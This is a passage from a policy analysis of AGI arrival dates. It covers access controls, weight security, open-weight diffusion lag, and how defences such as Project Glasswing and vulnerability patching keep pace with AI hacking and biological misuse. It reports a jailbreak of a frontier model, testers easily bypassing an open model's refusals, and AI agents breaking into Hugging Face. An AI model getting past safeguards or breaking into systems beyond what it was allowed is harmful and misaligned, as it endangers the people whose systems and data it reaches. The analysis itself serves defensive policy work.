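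In the same month Trump rejected calls for new guardrails. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report that he thought reining in AI required only a smart president. He also insisted that the United States was ahead of China. A leader who believes he is winning has no deadline to panic about, and he can later reverse a decision not to make rules. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Any signatory can easily abandon it, which makes it a poor safeguard but also means that nobody took a large, irreversible step in haste.

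### Evidence that the date itself changes behaviour

These cases don't show how much the expected date mattered on its own, because alarming forecasts tend to come with other alarming news. In 1957 the Soviet Union seemed hostile and technically brilliant, as well as close to having a large missile force. Americans would probably have hurried less if they had expected the same force in 1970 instead of 1960, but this can't be tested.

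Stoertz records that American analysts saw mid-1961 as the Soviet Union's best opportunity, because the United States would soon have better-protected bases. Planning around this window made even poor evidence seem worth acting on. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND. He remembered that he and Alain Enthoven, another young analyst there, turned down its very generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk say the same about pensions.

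This shows that people's beliefs about when something will happen can change how they live and what they work on. It is weaker evidence about governments, because RAND recruited people who already cared about nuclear war, and a president hears from many advisers who don't share their urgency.

War games could help show how AGI's arrival date affects players' decisions, but only if the organisers ran the same game with different dates and changed nothing else. The game that Katzke and Futerman cite is little help here because players fall behind and run out of time together, so the effects of the two pressures can't be separated. In an equivalent survey experiment, researchers would randomly tell some officials that AGI was likely in 2028 and others that it was likely in 2045, give both groups the same facts about China, and ask which policies they would support.

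The events of 2026 are rough evidence against the view that short forecasts reliably cause panic. Prominent forecasts shortened between the spring and the autumn, yet the White House, which had imposed compulsory measures in June, preferred voluntary ones in September. Its officials may not have believed the forecasts, in which case the events are little evidence of what they would do if they did.

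### Whether complacency is the more common mistake

Some readers of Belfield's essay objected to his choice of cases, in which Americans overestimated a rival. One argued that he was judging with hindsight, because the atomic scientists had to consider that Hitler might get the bomb first. Another pointed out that Belfield mentions underestimates but draws no lessons from them. For instance, American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years after the war. Belfield replied that he had meant to write a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake was more common.

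So far, complacency about AI looks more common than panic. Most groups of forecasters have underestimated recent progress, the White House weakened its order before signing it, and the commission's crash programme remained a proposal.

But complacency can also lead to panic. A government that has ignored a danger for years has no tested plan when the alarm comes, so it uses whatever power it already has. In June 2026 that was an export law, which forced Anthropic to cut off Americans in order to keep the model from foreigners. Officials and the company only then began to discuss how to judge whether a future jailbreak was serious. If they had agreed on a standard before the launch, they might have spent the 90 minutes applying it.

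Alarm has sometimes led to useful rules. In 1961, the year the missile gap turned out to be false, Thomas Schelling and others published several of the books that founded the modern study of arms control. Many members of the Harvard and MIT seminar that produced these books later joined the government, and the first agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms followed in 1972. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a quicker effect. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both measures were simple, and leaders had a draft of the test ban to work from because diplomats had been discussing one since the 1950s.

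## How an early arrival could leave powerful systems without access controls

Access controls determine who can use an AI system and for what. They include secure storage for a model's weights (its trained parameters), checks on customers, and rules about when a developer may publish a model. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because customers reached it only through an interface the company controlled. Nobody could have switched it off if strangers had already copied its weights. Some access controls take years to build, so AGI could arrive before they are ready.

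### How a capability leaves its first developer

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product without paying to develop it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while someone who had the weights could generate about 750 words for less than half a cent, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). By then, at least one and arguably two of the best models of their time had already leaked, in incidents involving Meta and the French company Mistral.

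A developer can also publish the weights deliberately, as many Chinese companies do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tests, but the testers got past these refusals with little effort.

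Most developers of closed models sell access through an interface that passes requests to computers they control. This keeps the weights private, but the developer still has to know who its customers are and whether those customers share their access. Chip makers face a similar problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys heavily from Nvidia, helped supply China with restricted chips.

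A rival with enough chips can build an equivalent system itself. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this gets cheaper. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same performance. In their notation, an investment of i dollars buys performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

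where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the calculations needed to train image-recognition models every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. If they also applied to language models, which is only an assumption, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $1 million a little over three and a half years later.

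As training gets cheaper, more people can train a model with a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The biggest spenders can also train more capable models with the same money, which they call the performance effect. A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, while each capability it discovers becomes common a few years later. Staying ahead helps a company sell its products, but it does not stop misuse, because a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime.

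Secrecy slows this process. OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. But employees who change jobs take what they know with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines how to protect this know-how. Its publisher, RAND, considers the know-how far harder to contain than model weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

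### A timing rule for controls

Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences against misuse depend on how much time passes between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or careless people. This is the diffusion lag, the time between the first system with a capability and its wide availability. Controls can also draw on any work that people did before the discovery, so:

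months without controls = (start of work + time the work takes) − (arrival date + diffusion lag)

If the answer is zero or less, the controls are ready in time.

In a hypothetical example, work on access controls starts in January 2026 and takes 48 months, so the controls are ready in January 2030. The diffusion lag, the time between AGI's arrival and its wide availability, is four months. If AGI arrives in January 2028, it becomes widely available in May 2028, and 20 months of uncontrolled access follow. If it arrives in January 2032, the controls are already in place, so there is no uncontrolled access.

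| Case | Controls ready | AGI widely available | Months without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in January 2028 | January 2030 | May 2028 | 20 |
| AGI arrives in January 2032 | January 2030 | May 2032 | 0 |
| AGI arrives in January 2032, but work starts in January 2030 | January 2034 | May 2032 | 20 |
| AGI arrives in January 2028, with a 12-month lag | January 2030 | January 2029 | 12 |
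| AGI arrives in January 2028, with no lag | January 2030 | January 2028 | 24 |
| Work starts only when AGI arrives, whatever the date | 48 months after arrival | 4 months after arrival | 44 |

The arrival date of AGI matters here only because it affects how much work on access controls people do beforehand, and they decide when to start partly based on when they expect AGI. If AGI arrives four years later but the work also starts four years later, the extra time doesn't help. A government that expects AGI in 2050 and postpones preparation until 2040 would be as exposed if AGI arrived in 2035 as if it arrived in 2028, since it would have done nothing in either case.

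Some controls are needed earlier than the rule suggests. Protection against theft has to be ready before AGI exists, because someone could steal it on the first day. Rules on publishing weights have to be ready before any developer wants to publish them. Protections outside the AI industry, such as fixes for vulnerable software, can be completed at any point during the lag.

The damage also extends beyond the 20 months, because controls that start in January 2030 can't recall a copy that someone downloaded in 2028. They can still restrict newer and stronger systems. Unfinished controls can also be useful. A developer halfway through a security programme may already be able to keep out ordinary criminals, even if it can't keep out foreign intelligence services.

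### How far open-weight models lag behind

The four months in the example match a recent measurement. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI scores models on an index of general capability and checks how long ago a closed model reached the same score as the best open-weight one. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the same kind of comparison for hacking ability.

| Measurement | Capability | Lag behind closed models |
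|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

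For its July figures, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest were suitable for someone with a technical job but little knowledge of hacking, and the hardest for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute also ran simulated attacks on company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

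AISI warns that these results do not support conclusions about other capabilities or predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sharp rise in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer open-weight model from Moonshot and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

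An open-weight model can be four months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them, because the lag is measured from when closed models reached its level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, a level that closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. Open-weight developers took 3.4 months to match the score of 51, but they may need much longer to reach 60. For AGI, the lag that matters is how long others will take to match the newest system, which nobody can measure until they have matched it.

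There are other reasons to think four months is too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of eight months would reduce the 20 months in the example to 16. The measurements also start from the closed model's release, but its developer may already have been using it privately for some time. A published model may also need expensive servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for home computers took up to a year to match the leading models.

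Other evidence suggests a shorter lag. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimated the open-weight models because the testers made no special effort to get their best performance. The lag would also shorten if Moonshot publishes the weights of its high-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, as it has promised.

Four to eight months is therefore a fair range for today's models, but it may be a poor guide to AGI. A large breakthrough could take competitors years to copy. A company or government that believed it had such a breakthrough might also stop publishing weights.

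The lag could also depend on the arrival date. If AGI comes early through enormous spending, few others can afford to repeat it. If it comes late because researchers lacked one crucial idea, chips will be far cheaper by the time someone finds it. At the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, a calculation that costs $64 billion in 2028 would cost $1 billion in 2040. Once the idea leaked, many companies and states could use it within months.

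### Protecting weights from states

RAND interviewed more than 30 security and AI specialists and defined five levels of protection. Level 1 can stop most amateurs, and level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. At level 5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It would keep model weights on a completely isolated network, supervise everyone who came near them and maintain eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND wrote that no developer could yet reach this level.

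According to RAND's study, some of the measures may take years, possibly five by SecurityWeek's account of it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gave five years for RAND's level 5 and placed most AI companies at level 2 or 3. Because the talk uses RAND's levels, its estimate may not be independent.

If developers had started in mid-2024 and needed five years, they would finish in mid-2029, about a year and a half after AGI arrived in the January 2028 case. If they start in January 2027, they will finish in January 2032, just as AGI arrives in the later case. The diffusion lag gives them no extra time.

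These dates are rough because the specialists disagreed about what states can do. Some thought level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. The work could be finished much sooner if the first group is right, but if the second group is right, those attackers could still get in however late AGI arrives.

Security plans were more developed by December 2026 than in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for AI data centres. Such a standard can save developers the time of working out what to build, but they still have to build it and accept slower research afterwards.

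A developer surprised by an early AGI could reduce the risk of theft within days by disconnecting the model from the internet and using it only inside a guarded building. RAND considers it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state using ordinary commercial security. But after disconnecting the model, the company would have nothing to sell while competitors sold their own models.

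### When the rules take effect

Several laws on advanced AI start before the end of 2028:

| Rule | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can investigate and fine developers, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model |
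| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Providers manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |

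The EU originally set the high-risk duties for August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the three state laws. Auditors in Illinois need a period of compliance to examine, so they are unlikely to publish much before 2028.

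If AGI arrived in January 2028 and spread after four months, nearly all of these rules would already apply, but most of them do little to control access. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the state laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law requires large developers to explain how they secure their model weights, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but a company could comply by describing security that would not stop a foreign intelligence service. The EU can restrict access by ordering a developer to withdraw a model, but the order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

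The American rules may also change. By 2 December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the November elections had given Democrats control of both houses from January. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

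Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A block that began in early 2027 would last until 2030, well after the early arrival in the worked example.

The existing federal measures, including the White House accord of September, are voluntary. The government's scheme for reviewing models before release does not cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the scheme leaves out the models that are hardest to control after release.

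### How haste opens or closes access

A company that has fallen behind may find it hard to sell its model but can still win users by giving it away. If it thinks AGI is close and customers will soon settle on one supplier, it has more reason to do so before it finishes testing. A government in a hurry might offer allies early access in return for help with export controls or sites for data centres. Each ally would then have to secure its own staff and computers, and the least careful one would be the easiest target for a thief.

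A hasty government order can also cut off access, as the American order against Claude Fable 5 did in June. That order would have disrupted far fewer people if Anthropic had already been able to check its users' nationality. A government that feared AGI was imminent might go further and take over the leading project. This would probably reduce the number of people with access, but it would leave very few people deciding who got it.

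In September, OpenAI used a gentler method for GPT-6 Astra called tiered access, in which the developer gives customers different capabilities depending on how thoroughly it has vetted them. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and that OpenAI limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Tiered access lets trusted defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems before everyone gets the same ability.

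The restrictions on Astra lose most of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. Based on the measurements above, open-weight models would match Astra's hacking abilities in four to seven months, or later if those abilities are unusually hard to copy. Someone who stole Astra's weights could ignore the restrictions immediately. The restrictions also require working filters and a way to check customers, and a developer cannot improvise either in the week it discovers a dangerous capability.

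### The case for releasing weights openly

Supporters of open release dispute that wider access is mainly a danger, because outsiders who have the weights can examine a model directly instead of trusting its developer. AISI says some of its safety research needs this kind of access. Pilz and colleagues mention a compromise called structured access, in which approved researchers study a model without receiving an unrestricted copy. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but the developer might still choose who could study its model and what they could see.

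Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals don't.

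Cost also matters to a small organisation. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was also less capable, so the costs are not directly comparable. A defender can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to a foreign company, but attackers can also run it on theirs, where nobody will monitor how they use it.

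Supporters of open-weight models also fear that a few companies or governments will control the most powerful technology in the world. Foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight because one American official signed a letter, whereas nobody could have taken an open-weight model away from them. This argument is strong for countries without a leading AI company. It is weaker as an answer to concentrated power in general, because whoever owns the most computers can run the most copies of any model, including an open-weight one.

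Openly releasing model weights could make a preventive attack less likely, since a state that can soon match its rival has less reason to fear that rival. Strong protection for weights has the opposite effect, because it preserves the leader's advantage. Governments may therefore have to choose between reassuring a rival state and keeping powerful systems away from criminals.

The strength of the case for openness depends on the capability. Publishing a model that writes good poetry harms almost nobody, but publishing one that helps amateurs make biological weapons could lead to deaths long after the developer regretted the release. A cautious developer could publish each model after a fixed delay, giving defenders time to use the closed version first. The delay would protect people only until another developer published an equivalent model, so if one company waited a year and a competitor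 waited four months, defenders would have four months.

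## Whether malicious uses spread faster than defences

A four-month delay before criminals get a dangerous capability helps only if defenders can use the time. James Fearon's main concern about short timelines is "escape", in which people with unregulated access to AI invent harmful uses.

### How a malicious use escapes

A malicious use has escaped when people who want to do the harm can do it, existing defences don't stop them, and nobody can withdraw the capability. Voice cloning has escaped because fraudsters can imitate a relative's voice on the phone, many victims believe them, and nobody can recall the software. The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had not escaped in June 2026, because Anthropic could still switch the model off.

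Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five stages. Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff:

| Stage | In the example | What could prevent or limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a model that writes convincing personal messages | Training the model to refuse such requests |
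| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to it | Vetting customers, keeping the weights private |
| Use | The criminal sends the emails | Hiding staff contact details, punishing offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal reaches secret files | Staff training, requiring a colleague's approval to open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Keeping false documents among the real ones |

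Once the capability has spread, only the measures in the last three rows can help. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy, and group them as adaptation.

Suppose 1,000 ill-intentioned people have access, 10% of them try an attack, 5% of the attempts succeed, and 20% of the successes do serious damage. Multiplying these stages together gives one serious attack. If ten times as many people get access, society can keep the number at one by cutting the share who try from 10% to 5% and the success rate from 5% to 1%. Each defence can be imperfect, provided their combined effect improves as fast as access spreads.

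### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the diffusion lag an "adaptation buffer" because it gives people time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. She wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed tracking AI chips and securing model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

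She thinks this cannot work for more than a few years, because the cost of any given capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would use the buffer to help power and water companies rework their security, build defensive software with the best models, and plan for recovery after a large attack. She suggests guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations, because she is not an expert in either field.

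The buffer also grows if developers delay the spread of a capability or testers recognise it sooner. If testers see a capability coming a year before any model has it, and copies take another six months to appear, defenders have eighteen months to prepare. Early testing is therefore useful even when nobody can slow the copying.

But the buffer can disappear if, as Toner points out, someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The first dangerous system would then be on thousands of computers from the beginning. She is also pessimistic about a world in which several new threats, an economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years.

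Defenders don't always use the time they have. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, then applies it and checks whether it works. The last step often fails because the people who need to act don't know about the measure, lack money or staff, or need other countries to cooperate. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

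### The WannaCry attack of 2017

WannaCry was a piece of malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes a tool that exploits the flaw, apparently stolen from the NSA |
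| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 27 June | NotPetya, another destructive program, spreads partly through the same flaw |

Microsoft released a fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack, and the hacking tool it used became public 28 days before. The attack still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had warned trusts in March and April to install the fix. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

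Hospitals had reasons to delay updates, which can stop a medical scanner from working and may need the manufacturer's approval. The attack slowed mainly because Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the program's code, which turned out to act as an off switch.

NotPetya struck 105 days after the fix was released, when the flaw was well known in the industry, and still caused billions of dollars of damage. Some victims had installed the fix, because NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords. Both attacks came within four months of the fix, which is how long open-weight models have recently taken to match closed ones on general ability. Defenders in 2017 already had a fix to install, while those facing a new AI capability may first have to find the flaws and write the fixes.

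### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI measures models' time horizon for hacking, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold under the earlier estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

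AISI does not know whether those two models began a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, so the test could no longer show where the model would fail. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which makes the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

The institute's simulated company networks better show how models perform across a whole attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack that AISI later used to test open-weight models. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model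 to finish a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

These networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. It did not conclude that the model could break into well-defended ones. This is only partly reassuring, because many hospitals, schools and town councils have small, weakly defended networks.

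### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use the delay to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

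The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Claude model. Microsoft warned customers to expect larger security updates for some time. The head start evidently worked for companies with the staff to repair their own code.

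It has worked much less well for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many commercial products include. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's first public count of reports and fixes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* gives the figures for serious flaws alone, and the security company VulnCheck published a later count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

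| Count | Flaws | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May, all flaws disclosed to open-source projects (Coopersmith) | 1,596 | 97 |
| May, serious flaws disclosed (The Indian Express) | 530 | 75 |
| November, all of Anthropic's findings (VulnCheck) | 37,966 | 217 |

The November total is not strictly comparable with the others, because it includes findings that Anthropic had not yet made public and about 1,650 duplicates. It also evidently leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws, and other fixes may have gone unrecorded too. But Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November and recorded only 15 more fixes, so discovery was clearly much faster than repair.

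Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Checking the reports also takes time. Outside firms and Anthropic assessed 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws and judged about 91% to be real, but only 62% to be serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject. However, its figures on the slow pace of repair agree with what Anthropic reported in May.

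A fix can help attackers at first. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance told TechTarget that an attacker can use a newly published fix as a blueprint for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic explains that the software industry by convention waits about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. This delay protects users less if an AI system can work out the flaw from the fix. Some users also take longer than 45 days to update, as WannaCry's victims had not done so 59 days after the fix appeared.

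Security specialist Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's April results suggest that Mythos was ahead at attacking networks, which is a different skill. Epoch AI reports an argument from other sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on several hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe.

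The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that defences or safeguards still work, or that few skilled criminals wanted to try. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic's work. This could mean the head start protected people, or that attackers already had easier ways in.

If open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview after the usual four to seven months, defenders' head start would have ended between early August and early November, with only about 200 recorded fixes to open-source software. Defenders may get more time if such a large jump is harder to copy. They seem to need it more for hiring people to repair flaws than for finding them.

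### Biological attacks

Biology is different because a software update can't protect people from a disease. Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, and the first still took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval in Britain. Much of the world waited longer for doses. A delay of four to eight months would be too short to develop a vaccine even at that speed. Defenders have to build general protections, such as disease monitoring and stores of masks, before they know what an attacker will use.

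Biological attackers also face obstacles that hackers don't. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they can make themselves ill. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed and it turned to nerve gas. Fearon notes that producing and delivering an agent on an industrial scale is difficult, and that the authorities can detect it more easily. He worries more about an agent that spreads by itself.

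The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling parts of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, the trial's primary measure, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the difference was not significant.

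The models may still have helped, because the percentages represent only four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. Even if ten people had finished with AI, twice as many as without it, chance could easily have explained the gap. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined estimate put its advantage at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

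The trial also used mid-2025 models, and its participants were neither trained biologists nor experienced at getting technical help from AI. By October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a similar trial with that year's models.

AISI's own studies are more worrying. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This result and the trial's could both be correct, since writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. But AISI also reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help, which is harder to reconcile with the trial.

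Developers set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger protection. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a funded team with trained scientists can use advice that a beginner cannot. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it had admitted in February that its long laboratory trial was ambiguous.

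The evidence that malicious uses are outpacing defences is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology. But a contagious pathogen could kill people on several continents before anyone identified it, whereas victims of a cyberattack can usually restore their computers. Governments have good reason to start work on biological defences while the evidence is still mixed.

### Whether a later date would help

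Extra years before AGI help if people use them to hire maintainers, replace old control systems and build vaccine factories, but they also give criminals more time with tools just short of AGI. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes both points. It says early AI capabilities might raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic until superintelligence developed ways to prevent one. The paper leans towards the view that wide use of AI before takeoff would do more good than harm, but describes its analysis as rough.

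Whether a later arrival is safer depends on how much preparation reduces the risk from AGI's new malicious uses, and how much risk existing tools carry in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI brings a burst of new malicious uses, with a 20% chance of a catastrophic attack if it arrives after one year of preparation and a 5% chance if it arrives after thirteen. Existing tools also carry a risk each year until AGI arrives, when better defences remove that risk.

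| Yearly risk while waiting | Total risk, AGI in one year | Total risk, AGI in thirteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 17% |
| 2% | 22% | 27% |
| 2% at first, falling by a fifth each year | 22% | 14% |

If the yearly risk is constant, the later date is safer only if that risk is below about 1.4%. If defences improve during the wait, the later date can be safer even if the risk starts above that level. The example favours an early date because it assumes that AGI ends the danger. If attackers kept finding new malicious uses after AGI arrived, an earlier date would avoid fewer dangerous years.

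The date also matters less for capabilities that already exist. Hospitals have to deal with models like Mythos Preview whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. The pace of progress matters more to them. If a hospital takes two years to replace its network, in that time the length of hacking task that AI can complete will grow eightfold at AISI's slower rate and about 34-fold at its faster one. A late arrival usually implies slower progress, but a decade of slow progress followed by a sudden jump would leave the hospital just as exposed.

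### Weapons in many hands

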